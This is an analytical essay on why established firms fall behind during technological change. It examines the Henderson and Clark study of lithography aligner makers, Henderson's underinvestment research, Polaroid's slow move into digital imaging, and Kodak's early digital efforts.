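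A firm may know little about why its methods work, as an example from the car industry shows. In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their traditional methods to design an engine hood in a new, thinner and lighter steel. In tests, the hood vibrated with the engine. The engineers investigated and found that the old methods worked well with the old steel, but that nobody quite knew why.

Henderson and Clark therefore expect an architectural change to cause established firms two problems. First, a firm may not recognise the change. A firm that has to replace light with x-rays can see that it lacks the right engineers, but one whose parts all look familiar may think it already understands the new product. Second, a firm that does recognise the change still has to build new knowledge while its channels, filters and strategies direct people's attention to the old links.

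### The records and the market shares

Henderson and Clark's field study took two years. Its main data are the research and development costs and sales revenue of every product development project in the industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer on each project where possible, and used internal company records where they could get them. They sent a draft history of each firm to the people interviewed and to others who knew the firm well, and discussed its accuracy with them by telephone.

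This checking would catch wrong dates and figures, but it protects less well against hindsight, because the interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew which firms had lost. Clark had also developed the idea of architectural innovation before the study began, and the two researchers chose this industry partly because it had several examples of established firms in trouble. Their evidence can therefore show how such failures happen, but not how common they are.

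The table gives each firm's share, in percent, of all sales of each type of machine up to 1986, adjusted for inflation.

| Firm | Contact | Proximity | Scanners | Steppers, first generation | Steppers, second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobilt | 44 | – | under 1 | – | – |
| Kasper | 17 | 8 | – | 7 | – |
| Canon | – | 67 | 21 | 9 | – |
| Perkin-Elmer | – | – | 78 | 10 | under 1 |
| GCA | – | – | – | 55 | 12 |
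| Nikon | – | – | – | – | 70 |

No firm led in more than one column. The last column is the least reliable because second-generation steppers had only just come onto the market in 1986.

On its own, this pattern is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake. In Reinganum's model of successive innovations, an incumbent that faces five challengers and calculates perfectly keeps its lead less than one time in six, so it would lose four times in a row more than 48 percent of the time ((5/6)⁴). Leadership also changed once without a change of architecture. Kulicke and Soffa, which sold the first successful contact aligner in 1965, had nearly all of a very small market for years, but by 1974 Cobilt and Kasper had replaced it as leaders with their own contact aligners. The actions of engineers inside the firms are stronger evidence.

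### Kasper and the gap mechanism

Kasper started in 1968 and was profitable by 1973. Its designers were good at improving contact aligners, and in those five years they cut the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns to five (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre).

The trouble came from one part, the gap-setting mechanism. In a contact aligner, this mechanism separates the mask and wafer only while the operator lines them up. Contact between the two then keeps them parallel during the exposure, so small errors in the mechanism hardly matter. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Its ability to do this depends on how it connects to the rest of the machine as well as on its own design.

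Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a modified contact aligner. Its engineers slightly changed the old gap mechanism, and the company sold the machine as a routine addition to its product line. From 1974, nearly half of the aligners Kasper sold had the proximity setting, but customers rarely used it because it did not work well.

Some customers complained about accuracy. Poor alignment has two possible causes, an unsteady gap mechanism or distortion of the wafer during processing. People at Kasper believed processing had caused most of the problems with contact aligners, so they blamed it again for many of the new complaints. They "knew" the mechanism was good enough and spent very little time on it.

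When Canon's proximity aligner appeared, a team at Kasper examined it using criteria that dated from Kasper's years with contact aligners and that the company still applied to its own machines. Canon's machine was better in large part because Canon had redesigned the gap mechanism. The team did not notice the redesign, because the mechanism was unimportant by its criteria, and it pronounced the machine "merely a copy" of Kasper's. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

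This comes close to what a claim of adaptation lag requires. The rule about processing errors had served Kasper well, and people kept using it after the new machine made it wrong. An outdated belief that the gap mechanism was adequate also played a part. Customers were sending in evidence against that belief, but the engineers' usual way of sorting complaints led them to discount it, so the belief went uncorrected.

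The case also shows that launch dates can be a poor measure of lag. Kasper was the first firm to offer a proximity setting, so its launch date shows no lag. But its engineers failed to give the gap mechanism the attention it needed, and that lag lasted from the early complaints until the firm closed its aligner business.

It is less clear how much of Kasper's decline this error explains. Its sales fell steadily from 1974, years too early for Canon's machine to be the cause but about the right time for Perkin-Elmer's scanner. Chip History's *Perkin Elmer*, a web page on the scanner, puts typical yields with the older aligners at 10 or 20 percent and repeats a rumour that Intel was getting about 70 percent with the new machine. Henderson and Clark add that Kasper changed its top managers several times, had trouble running a high-volume factory, and could not design an automatic alignment system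 that was accurate enough. The alignment problem may have mattered a good deal. Pieczulewski's *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (1995) dates Canon's entry to 1979 and describes its machine as an automated proximity aligner, so Canon may have won customers through automation as well as through a better gap.

However, Pieczulewski reports that Canon's machine was good enough for many chipmakers to use instead of the more expensive scanners and steppers. So a good proximity aligner could still sell five years after the scanner arrived, and Kasper had missed an opportunity, even if the scanner would have taken some of Kasper's sales anyway.

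### Perkin-Elmer, GCA and Nikon

In the late 1970s, engineers at Perkin-Elmer compared their scanners with the new steppers. They accurately forecast how each component of the two systems would improve, but they did not foresee how better resists and lenses would work together to give steppers a decisive advantage. GCA took the lead.

GCA's own lead was large but short. It held 90 percent of the world stepper market around 1980, according to Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*. Nikon introduced its first stepper that year. When Nikon later brought out a second-generation machine, GCA at first concluded that Nikon had copied its design, as Kasper had concluded about Canon.

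GCA later understood how serious the threat was and tried to build a competitive machine. Its engineers worked in departments organised by component, and the communication channels between departments followed the layout of the first-generation stepper. They could push each component to its limits, but they had great difficulty working out why Nikon's stepper performed better. Nikon's advantage came mainly from how it had joined the optical system to the rest of the machine, and GCA had few engineers assigned to understand such connections. GCA's second-generation steppers did not perform as well as customers required.

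GCA is better evidence than Kasper for the fixed-routines explanation, because its people had given up the mistaken belief and still could not produce a good machine. But some of the delay was ordinary learning time, since Nikon had to learn the new architecture too. Henderson and Clark argue that an entrant can organise itself around the new design from the start, while an established firm has to find out which of its old habits to drop when many of them are still useful.

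### Spending too little or achieving too little

GCA's history does not show whether the company spent too little on the new stepper or got too little for what it spent. Economic models of incentives explain underspending, while theories of organisation explain poor results from the money spent. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used statistics from the same industry to separate the two.

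The two theories are difficult to separate because both usually predict that incumbents will lead in minor innovations and entrants in major ones. Henderson therefore distinguished two senses of "radical". An innovation is radical in the economic sense if it leaves the old product unable to compete, which Arrow called a drastic innovation. It is radical in the organisational sense if it makes a firm's existing knowledge and procedures obsolete. According to the AcaWiki summary *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, all the innovations in her data were incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organisational sense. The sales record fits the economic classification, since customers were still buying every type of aligner in 1986.

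With innovations like these, the replacement effect is weak, and an incumbent has at least as much reason to invest as an entrant. If incentives alone explained the outcome, incumbents would have outspent entrants on every kind of project and got similar results per dollar.

Henderson found that incumbents invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as the economic models predict. But when incumbents pursued innovations that were radical in the organisational sense, their research was significantly less productive than the entrants', a result that Reinganum's race model cannot produce.

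More surprisingly, Wu, Wan and Levinthal quote her conclusion that incumbents appear to have invested no more than entrants in these harder projects because they "rationally anticipated less productive research efforts". On this reading, limited spending was a sensible response to low productivity rather than its cause.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that a new product is worth 8 million dollars to the incumbent and 7 million to an entrant, and that the research costs 2 million. The entrant has a 40 percent chance of success. The incumbent's old procedures cut its chance to 20 percent. The expected gains, in millions, are:

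- Entrant: 0.4 × 7 − 2 = 0.8
- Incumbent: 0.2 × 8 − 2 = −0.4
- Incumbent, if its research were as productive as the entrant's: 0.4 × 8 − 2 = 1.2

The incumbent is right to decline, although it has more at stake than the entrant. Its managers are making a reasoned choice, but declining is reasonable only because the firm's routines have handicapped it. An economist who saw the refusal but did not know about the handicap might attribute it to cannibalization. Henderson similarly warns that testing the economic theory while ignoring organisation will give spurious or noisy results.

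Her phrase "rationally anticipated" is harder to reconcile with the case histories. Kasper's managers thought that the gap mechanism was fine and that the proximity aligner needed only small changes. If they had expected their research to go badly, they would have known that something was wrong with their approach. Managers who underestimate a job will spend modestly on it, as will managers who expect to do it badly, so spending figures alone can't show which happened. At Kasper, the evidence favours underestimation.

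### Optics, manufacturing and Japanese customers

Low research productivity could have several causes. If a project's success is measured by sales, anything that stopped a machine from selling could look like poor research, including bad lenses, a poorly run factory or customers in the wrong country. These are plausible alternatives to the architectural explanation because Canon and Nikon, the winners of two of the four contests, were Japanese camera and optics companies.

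Optics is a plausible explanation for the outcome of the contest between GCA and Nikon. Industry experts told Chuma and Aoshima that Nikon and Canon had the best projection lenses until the mid-1990s. Both firms made their own lenses, while GCA bought lenses from the German company Carl Zeiss. Chuma and Aoshima also say that Canon, which came late to steppers, overtook GCA through better optics and precision machinery.

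Optics explains much less about the other contests. Contact and proximity aligners print with the mask's shadow, so Kasper's machines had no projection lens that could have been at fault. Perkin-Elmer was one of the foremost optical-instrument companies in the United States, according to Invention & Technology, but it still lost the lead to GCA. A firm that bought its lenses could also lead. The Dutch company ASML bought all its projection lenses from Zeiss and had 45 percent of the world market in the first half of 2002, ahead of Nikon and Canon. That comparison is imperfect, because by then better measuring methods had removed most of the difference between the three firms' lenses.

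The effects of optics and architecture are also hard to separate at Nikon. Henderson and Clark trace its advantage to how the optical system fitted into the whole machine, and a company that makes both the lens and the machine can do this more easily. GCA may have suffered from using an outside lens supplier and from organising its departments by component, but the records do not show how much each contributed.

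The case for manufacturing quality is strongest for Kasper. Henderson and Clark accept that Kasper lacked some component knowledge, since a proximity aligner needs a more accurate and stable gap mechanism as well as a better understanding of how that mechanism connects to the rest of the machine. Canon's skill in precision machinery would have helped with both. But Kasper's engineers spent little time on the mechanism because they saw nothing wrong with it, which is hard to attribute to a lack of manufacturing skill.

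Demand from Japan accounts for a large part of the American firms' decline in the 1980s. Pieczulewski reports that world sales of lithography and related equipment rose from $415 million in 1982 to $1.2 billion in 1989, while American suppliers' sales fell from $240 million to $215 million. The American firms kept most of their existing business but got none of the growth, much of which was in Japan. Japanese chipmakers made at least 90 percent of one important generation of memory chips, and Nikon's stepper came out of a research consortium that began in 1976 and was partly backed by the Japanese government. Nikon became the largest supplier in Japan in 1983 and in the world by 1990, as one would expect if Japanese customers gave it its start.

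Pieczulewski rejects the claim that Japan made a concerted effort to keep foreign suppliers out. He points instead to the growth of the Japanese market and a common perception that American suppliers were slow to respond to customers' requests. Slow responses could simply be bad service, but the way Kasper handled complaints would also cause them.

Japanese demand probably made GCA lose much more market share than its engineering problems alone would have, so the size of that loss overstates how much GCA's routines hurt it. But Japanese demand came too late to explain Kasper's decline, and it can't explain why GCA displaced Perkin-Elmer, since both were American firms. It also doesn't explain why GCA's engineers could not work out how a rival's machine outperformed theirs.

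### A mistaken forecast that the whole industry shared

If outdated beliefs explain why incumbents lose to entrants, incumbents should hold such beliefs more often than entrants. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes a mistaken belief common among experts across the industry. From 1977, they predicted that machines using light would soon reach a physical limit and that x-rays or electron beams would replace them.

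The prediction rested on two formulas. Resolution is the size of the smallest image that a machine can focus, so a smaller figure is better. Depth of focus is the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp. The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens:

- Resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture
- Depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

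Around 1980, the experts took k₁ to be 1 and k₂ to be 0.5, and chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Setting 0.5/(numerical aperture)² equal to 3/(numerical aperture) gives a largest usable aperture of about 0.167. Shorter wavelengths then seemed the only way to improve resolution further. The shortest wavelength the experts thought practical was about 0.24 microns, which put the resolution limit at 0.24 / 0.167, or about 1.44 microns.

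The formulas were right, but the values put into them changed. Lens makers built much larger lenses, chipmakers learned to work with less depth of focus, and new resists helped bring k₁ down to 0.8 in production and below 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture of 0.43 and a k₁ of 0.8, the same wavelength gives a resolution of about 0.45 microns. By 1994, experts had revised the limit to about 0.2 microns. Henderson argues that years of small improvements had led people to take current performance for granted and mistake it for a physical limit.

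Perkin-Elmer's engineers made a similar mistake when they forecast each component correctly but missed how the components would combine. But the error shared across the industry pushed firms towards new technology too early. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on x-ray lithography, while chip factories kept using light as their standard method. Outdated assumptions can therefore make firms switch too early as well as too late. When everyone in an industry shares these assumptions, they do not explain why one firm loses to another.

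### Answers to the four questions

The losing firms foresaw the new machines better than complacent firms would have. Kasper was the first to offer proximity alignment, and Perkin-Elmer studied steppers while it still led the market. But the losing firms did not foresee which connections between parts would matter. A board would not have discovered this by asking only whether its engineers knew about the new technology, because they did.

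Henderson and Clark report that the established firm also invested heavily in nearly every case, but Henderson's later statistics show that this spending achieved less than the entrants' did. In Clark Gilbert's terms, these firms had largely overcome resource rigidity but suffered from routine rigidity. This counts against reasoned delay as the main explanation, although managers may have limited their spending for good reasons once they expected poor results.

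The firms responded differently to changed incentives. GCA acted once its staff recognised the threat, so its remaining difficulty was carrying out the decision. Kasper changed little despite years of evidence from complaints and unused proximity settings. Neither firm behaved like an incumbent that had been holding back a good design until a rival forced it to act, which the preemption models allow.

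Recurrence is the hardest to judge because most of the repetition was across firms. Kasper and GCA each dismissed a better machine as a copy of their own. They did so years apart and over different technologies, which suggests a common mechanism. The best evidence of recurrence within a single firm is Kasper's handling of complaints.

Canon fits the pattern less well. It led in proximity aligners, then took 21 percent of scanner sales and 9 percent of first-generation stepper sales, well behind the leaders. But it later became one of the two main stepper suppliers, and together with Nikon it had 70 to 75 percent of the market until about 1995. Success with one architecture did not stop Canon from learning another, though it took several years. Both firms then lost market share to ASML, which Chuma and Aoshima attribute to the two firms' reliance on in-house research as the industry came to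 depend more on science. They concluded that product architecture was not a major cause of ASML's success.

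## Polaroid: a case study of managers' beliefs

The best-known account of Polaroid is Tripsas and Gavetti's *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (2000). In their account, Polaroid's engineers got the new technology largely right, unlike Kasper's, who misjudged a part of their own machine, but senior managers did not want the business it led to. Earlier researchers in Nelson and Winter's tradition had explained slow adaptation mainly by the way firms learn. Tripsas and Gavetti argued that managers' understanding of their business also matters, because it influences where a firm searches and therefore which skills it builds.

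They set out to explain Polaroid's slow and expensive response to digital imaging. They relied largely on interviews with people from the company and published their study a year before it went bankrupt. Gavetti later made a bigger claim with weaker evidence. In *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, he wrote that Polaroid failed because its managers refused to adapt their beliefs.

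### Two beliefs from instant photography

Edwin Land, Polaroid's founder, invented the first instant camera in 1947. Over the next thirty years, the company's sales grew 23 percent a year and its profits 17 percent, according to Michael Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides drawn from Tripsas and Gavetti's study. By the end of that period, managers held two beliefs about how the company made money.

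One of the managers' beliefs was that the profit was in film. Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and earned its money on film, where gross profit was usually above 60 percent. People in the company called this the razor and blade model. Under this model, a camera that used no film would bring in nothing after it was sold. A former employee explained in Boston Magazine's *Losing Focus*, written soon after the bankruptcy, that a typical buyer used five packs of film in the first year, two and a half in the second and fewer after that. Polaroid therefore had to sell 1.5 million cameras a year just to keep film sales steady.

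The other belief was that large research projects create their own markets. Land told his inventors to make products that nobody had thought to ask for, and the company saw little need for market research. Its great success was the SX-70, an instant camera that took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop before its launch in 1972. The new factories nearly crippled Polaroid, as Peter Buse explains in *The Camera Does the Rest* (2016), but the camera paid off once cheaper models went on sale.

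Both beliefs had worked under earlier conditions, which is the minimum requirement for a claim of adaptation lag. But the research-led approach had also failed badly once. Polavision, an instant home-movie system released in 1977, could not compete with video and Super-8 film, and Polaroid wrote off $68 million. Managers who still trusted big projects in the 1980s had therefore seen what could go wrong, but they had no comparable warning about film.

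### From the research unit of 1981 to the camera of 1996

Polaroid anticipated digital imaging. In 1980 it applied for patents on an electronic camera with a light-sensing chip, tape storage and a large screen on the back. It set up a research unit for electronic imaging in 1981, and in 1984 it commissioned a 63-page report, which Buse quotes, on the future of photography. Polaroid depended on selling film for prints, but the report forecast that amateurs would process their photographs electronically, view them on a television and store them on optical disks, with paper prints as an option.

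Polaroid opened a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digital imaging received more than 40 percent of the company's research and development money by 1989 and 66 percent by 1996. Davies concludes that Polaroid was good at developing the technologies but bad at turning them into products. In 1997 established products still brought in more than 90 percent of revenue.

The most striking technical success was a digital camera with about a million pixels. Gavetti reports a working prototype by 1993, arguably the first of its kind for consumers. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, a page from an online camera collection, dates the prototype to 1992, and Enterprise Garage's *Case Study*, a blog summary of Tripsas and Gavetti's paper, dates it to 1991. Polaroid announced the finished camera, the PDC-2000, on March 11, 1996. By that year, more than forty firms were selling digital cameras.

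Few ordinary consumers can have bought the PDC-2000, which Buse counts as Polaroid's first consumer digital camera, because it cost roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In the launch announcement, which the blog Wanafoto reprints, executive vice president Henry Ancona recommended it to professionals in business and government. Even in 1996, Polaroid was some way from selling digital cameras to the people who bought its instant ones. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2001.

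### Which digital projects got the money

The razor and blade belief shows most clearly in the digital projects that managers liked. In the mid-1980s the digital imaging group worked on PIF ("printing in the field"), a planned digital version of the classic Polaroid camera that would capture a picture electronically and print it on the spot. Polaroid could then have kept selling supplies for the prints. Neither the image capture nor the printing was good enough yet. According to Digitalkameramuseum, the 8801, an electronic still camera from 1988, also worked with a printer that used Polaroid film.

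After PIF, the group dropped the printer and concentrated on the camera. Its members thought digital cameras were the future of photography and that Polaroid should sell them even if they used no film. Many members were new to the company. Enterprise Garage reports that Polaroid hired about 300 digital imaging engineers in the 1990s and that nearly all left within five years. Senior managers kept to the film-based business model and overruled the group.

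Helios, a laser printer for hospital scans that used Polaroid's own dry film, was the project that suited the managers' model. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported a list price of $55,000 to $60,000. A hospital that bought the printer would then need film for every image it printed. According to Enterprise Garage, Helios got up to four times as much money as the digital camera.

Gavetti writes that the digital group, having lost the argument over the camera, had to turn to a digital X-ray machine that flopped. He presumably means Helios. But Polaroid had started Helios in 1986, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so managers did not conceive it as a substitute after rejecting the camera. The two projects ran in parallel for years, and managers repeatedly gave more resources to Helios, which used film.

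Helios also helps to separate this belief from fear of cannibalization. A digital camera threatened sales of instant film, so the replacement effect alone could explain the managers' coolness towards it. In hospitals, however, Polaroid had little left to protect, because its instant prints had lost most of that market in the late 1970s. Managers spent heavily there anyway, on another product that would earn its money from film. A general belief about where profit comes from explains that choice better than fear for existing sales does. A simpler explanation, though, is that Polaroid's chemists were good at film and hospitals were still buying it.

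The belief in big research projects also did damage. Polaroid introduced Helios to radiologists in 1989 but did not ship the large-format version until the end of 1995. The machine then printed 34 films an hour, while a rival from 3M printed 120, according to *Polaroid moves Helios forward as parent company restructures* (Diagnostic Imaging, 1996). Polaroid later agreed to sell the technology to Sterling Diagnostic Imaging. Enterprise Garage blames the sales force, which was supposedly the same one that dealt with K-Mart and Walmart. But the sales force can't be the whole explanation, because Polaroid also distributed Helios through Picker, a specialist in medical imaging.

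The Captiva, an instant camera that reached American shops in 1993, cost about $300 million to develop. Market research had shown that it wouldn't sell at more than $60. Polaroid charged $120, and the camera failed. That summer the chairman, Mac Booth, announced that the company would never again develop a camera in this way. Booth had therefore publicly given up on big photographic projects while the razor and blade model survived.

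Polaroid's pride in image quality may have delayed the digital camera as well. Buse thinks film profits are the most obvious reason for the delay, but adds that the laboratories were never satisfied with the resolution of their digital prototypes and hesitated to release them while film was sharper. Managers could defend this hesitation as protecting the brand. Engineers also dismissed the i-Zone, a cheap instant camera with stamp-sized prints, as a toy. The marketing staff got their way, and three months after its launch in 1999 it was the best-selling camera in America. Its success suggests that many customers cared less about quality than the engineers did.

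### The belief was half right

One manager told Tripsas and Gavetti that "all the money is in the software", meaning the film, and none in the hardware, the cameras. This belief combines two forecasts, that cameras would earn very little and that people would keep buying film.

The forecast that digital cameras would earn thin margins was correct, at least for Polaroid. By 2000 its name was on a line of cheap digital cameras that sold very well in stores like Wal-Mart, but the margins were so small that the company still struggled to make a profit. According to Enterprise Garage, managers had also feared that digital imaging would force them to compete with Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi. That was a sound reason to expect thin margins, and it had nothing to do with habits from instant photography.

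The forecast about film proved wrong, but only gradually. Boston Magazine put worldwide sales in 2000 at more than 60 million conventional cameras, roughly 14 million instant cameras and 11 million digital cameras, so digital cameras made up about 13 percent of the total. Ulysses Yannas, an analyst who had followed Polaroid since 1967, estimated that 28 million Polaroid cameras were still in use around the time of the bankruptcy and brought in more than $1.1 billion a year from film. He predicted that film would still earn a profit of $285 million in 2005 even if Polaroid never sold another instant camera. He may have been too hopeful, but he was an informed outsider who still considered the film business valuable in 2001.

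If managers turned down the camera in 1993 because film had better margins, they made the wrong comparison. The relevant figure, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model of preemption, was the film profit that a refusal would save. By 1996 forty rivals were in the market, so a refusal by Polaroid alone saved very little film profit.

It is harder to say when this should have been clear. The 1984 report gave managers a reason to doubt that demand for prints would last, but no date by which it would end. A camera like the PDC-2000 would presumably have cost at least as much in 1993 as it did in 1996, when it was far too expensive for most Polaroid owners. Three to five years passed between prototype and product, but nobody has established when selling the camera became the better choice. It could have been 1992 for professional users and several years later for everyone else.

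### Whether an earlier camera would have saved the company

A rough calculation shows how much a digital camera business would have needed to earn to replace film. The film revenue is Yannas's estimate, and the 60 percent is the low end of Polaroid's usual gross profit on film. The camera's margin and price are assumptions.

- Film revenue in a year: $1.1 billion
- Gross profit at 60 percent: $660 million
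- Digital camera sales needed for the same profit at a 20 percent margin: $3.3 billion
- Cameras needed at $300 each: 11 million

At a 20 percent margin, Polaroid would have had to sell as many digital cameras as the whole world bought in 2000. Even at a 40 percent margin, it would have needed half of the world market, and no plausible head start would have given it that share.

Polaroid could have survived as a smaller company without replacing all of its film profit. Only part of its business depended on consumers. One executive put the consumer share of revenue in 2000 at about 55 percent, according to WhatTheyThink's *Polaroid Announces Revolutionary Digital Printing Technologies*, with the rest coming from commercial uses such as passport photographs. A modest camera business and a slowly shrinking film business might have covered the company's costs if those costs had been lower.

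Some firms that started early still failed. The Swedish camera maker Hasselblad began exploring digital imaging in the early 1980s but was collapsing in the early 2000s, according to a researcher who studied its records and wrote about them on the photography site Luminous Landscape. Smartphones later destroyed most of the market for simple digital cameras, and a student concludes in an essay from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard that Polaroid would therefore have lost out anyway. That is probably true, but it's a poor excuse for the managers of 1993, who didn't know that smartphones were coming and could have made money from digital cameras for ten years before smartphones arrived.

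### Debt, a new chief executive and cuts to research

Debt is the strongest rival explanation for the bankruptcy. Before 1988 Polaroid owed $225 million. It then borrowed to fight off a takeover bid by Shamrock Holdings, and its debt rose to $830 million. At an assumed interest rate of 8 percent, the extra $605 million would have cost about $48 million a year. That is more than Polaroid's net loss in 1996, which was $41 million according to the encyclopedia entry *Polaroid Corporation*.

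But Polaroid had a chance to pay off this debt in 1991, when Kodak paid it $925 million for infringing its instant photography patents. Before tax, that was enough to cover everything Polaroid owed. Boston Magazine reports that Booth put $300 million of the money into a factory for dry medical film, $300 million into research for the same business, and $300 million into the Captiva. All three investments depended on selling film. Polaroid therefore still had some of the debt it couldn't pay in 2001 because its managers had chosen film projects over repayment ten years earlier, so the debt and the razor and blade belief are not really separate causes.

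Gary DiCamillo, who came from the toolmaker Black & Decker, became Polaroid's chief executive in 1995. Within months he stopped additional research spending on medical imaging and graphic arts while he reviewed them. Both belonged to a digital imaging division that had lost $190 million in 1995, more than the whole company's net loss of $140 million. Davies gives a smaller figure for digital imaging, $120 to $130 million, without saying which years or products it covers. By either figure, Polaroid was losing a lot of money on new technology, so the trouble can't have been a refusal to invest.

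DiCamillo's cuts came too late to explain why a prototype that existed by 1993 reached customers only in 1996. But the cuts, and the sale of the microelectronics laboratory to MIT in 1993, may have weakened Polaroid's later digital work. Polaroid designed the PDC-2000's sensor itself, but a camera it announced with Intel in 1998 used Intel's chips and software.

If managers' beliefs were the problem, a new chief executive from outside who did not share them should have changed many decisions at once. DiCamillo did change several: he gave up Helios, worked with Intel and sold cheap digital cameras. But he remained committed to prints. *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*, an InternetNews article, reported that not long before the bankruptcy he was promoting two instant printing technologies for digital images, Opal and Onyx, as "real game changers". A former marketing manager told Boston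 Magazine that nobody wanted to hear that the film business was declining. The belief in prints may have outlasted the people who first held it, since DiCamillo had surrounded himself with Polaroid veterans. Or printing may have been what Polaroid did best, and an outsider looking for a way to use the company's skills came to the same conclusion.

Other explanations for Polaroid's failure have little to do with digital cameras. Cheap 35mm cameras and one-hour processing had been taking Polaroid's customers since the 1980s, and they offered sharper pictures that were easy to copy. *The Polaroid Promise*, a conference paper that draws on archives and interviews, argues that broken social commitments to workers and the public also contributed. One-hour processing is the more serious alternative explanation, because it competed directly with instant film years before digital cameras were cheap.

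### What interviews at one company can establish

By the late 1990s, everyone Tripsas and Gavetti could interview knew that digital photography was growing and that Polaroid's digital projects had lost money. People who had argued for the camera had reason to remember the argument as clear-cut. Managers who had opposed it might have cited the razor and blade model because it sounded respectable, when they were actually worried about competing with Sony. Interviews alone can't show which motive came first.

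The spending is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Polaroid spent its digital budget on printers and the money it received from Kodak on film, as the outdated-beliefs explanation predicts. This makes the case study's central claim fairly convincing, that managers who expected profit to come from film gave the digital camera their engineers had built less money and less urgency than a film product.

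A single company can't show how much the belief mattered, because there is no comparable company with the same debt but different managers, or with the same managers but no takeover bid. The case also doesn't show how often firms with similar beliefs do well. Internal records might change this account. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, used internal documents as well as published sources and found limited evidence of inertia at Kodak, which had a very similar reputation and similarly high film margins. For Polaroid, the most useful document would be a forecast from about 1993 of film sales with and without a Polaroid digital camera on the market. If managers had one and it showed film sales holding up, they made a reasoned bet that failed. If they never asked for one, the case for an unexamined belief would be much stronger.

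## Kodak: archives, insiders and the comparison with Fujifilm

Eastman Kodak dominated amateur photography for about a century and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. In the popular version of its decline, a Kodak engineer built the first digital camera in 1975, managers shelved it to protect film, and competitors took the market with the technology Kodak had ignored. If that were true, Kodak would be a clearer case of adaptation lag than Polaroid, whose managers spent heavily on digital imaging but preferred products that used film.

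The part about 1975 is roughly right, but Kodak did not ignore the technology. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) traces the company's attempts to find new businesses from the 1970s to its bankruptcy, and concludes that neither fear of cannibalization nor rigid routines can fully explain its decline.

Film had been the source of Kodak's profit almost from the start. George Eastman sold his first Kodak camera for $25 in 1888 and had a one-dollar model by 1900. He could sell cameras cheaply because he expected each one to use at least twenty spools of film. By the 1980s the company employed more than 145,000 people and did 2 percent of all industrial research in the United States.

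### The camera of 1975

Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer at Kodak, built his prototype camera around a light-sensing chip of a type developed at Bell Labs. The camera took 10,000-pixel pictures, which the user viewed on a television. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. Managers objected that the resolution was low, that the camera would cost too much and that customers had shown no interest in looking at photographs on a television.

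These objections are well founded. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, 80 percent of the film cameras in use in the 1980s cost less than $50, and a digital camera needed more than two million pixels to match their pictures. Sasson's camera had about one two-hundredth as many pixels.

Sony's experience also supports the managers. In August 1981 it showed a prototype electronic camera, the Mavica, with 279,300 pixels and an expected price of about $660. When the Mavica reached American shops in 1987, it cost $4,000, and Sony was aiming it at newspapers instead of families. Sony had no film business to protect, so fear of cannibalizing film sales can't explain the delay; the technology was not ready for ordinary buyers.

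Some people at Kodak did fear for the film business. In the late 1970s, Sasson's supervisor asked Douglass Harvey, the head of their division, whether Sasson should continue with the camera. Harvey supposedly replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." An early draft of the Kodak study by Vinokurova and Kapoor reports the exchange without giving a source. If the report is accurate, Harvey approved the project despite disliking where it might lead.

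### How the study chose its 24 decisions

In a later and fuller working paper, Vinokurova and Kapoor say they read executives' speeches, the employee newspaper, technical reports, annual reports from 1958 to 2006 and the company's filings with the financial regulator. They also interviewed 27 people who had worked at Kodak for an average of 24 years. They used this material to build a timeline of 24 decisions between 1972 and 2007. Five were changes of leadership, ten were product launches, and nine were acquisitions, sales of businesses or reorganisations.

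The timeline overrepresents action because the researchers drew most of its entries from the chief executives' letters to shareholders. Executives use such letters to describe what the company has done and seldom mention a product they decided to leave in the laboratory. The researchers also left out launches based on existing technology, such as Kodak's disposable film cameras of 1987. A list compiled this way will show plenty of renewal at almost any large company, and it can't show how often Kodak failed to act.

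The interviews partly made up for this. Each interviewee named the decisions they considered critical, and some described a search for a buyer that the annual reports had never mentioned. In the mid-1990s, Kodak's chief executive and finance chief tried to sell the whole company. They held merger talks with firms including Xerox, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, but none bought it. Managers who were simply following old routines would probably not have tried to sell the company.

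### Early, expensive and finally first

According to the working paper by Vinokurova and Kapoor, Kodak's forecasters were predicting by 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, and from the early 1980s the company put about a third of its research budget into digital technology. Both claims come from the working paper, and neither appears in the published article. If the working paper describes the forecast correctly, the forecast was remarkably good, because sales of digital cameras caught up with sales of film cameras in 2002.

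Kodak built a sensor with 1.4 million pixels in 1986, when rival electronic cameras had fewer than 400,000. In 1991 it introduced the DCS, a professional digital camera built on a Nikon body, at $20,000 to $25,000. It had sold 974 by 1994, which would have brought in at most $24 million. The first consumer digital camera it made, the QuickTake 100, went on sale under Apple's name in 1994 for $749. Vinokurova and Kapoor put first-year sales at 80,000, but in their working paper they put total sales at 40,000 and say these disappointed Apple.

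These products lost a lot of money. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year, according to the working paper. Fisher later explained, "We thought that digital would come fast." The business broke even in 2003, and Kodak led the American market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005. By then many firms were competing on price, and smartphones soon made separate cameras unnecessary for most people.

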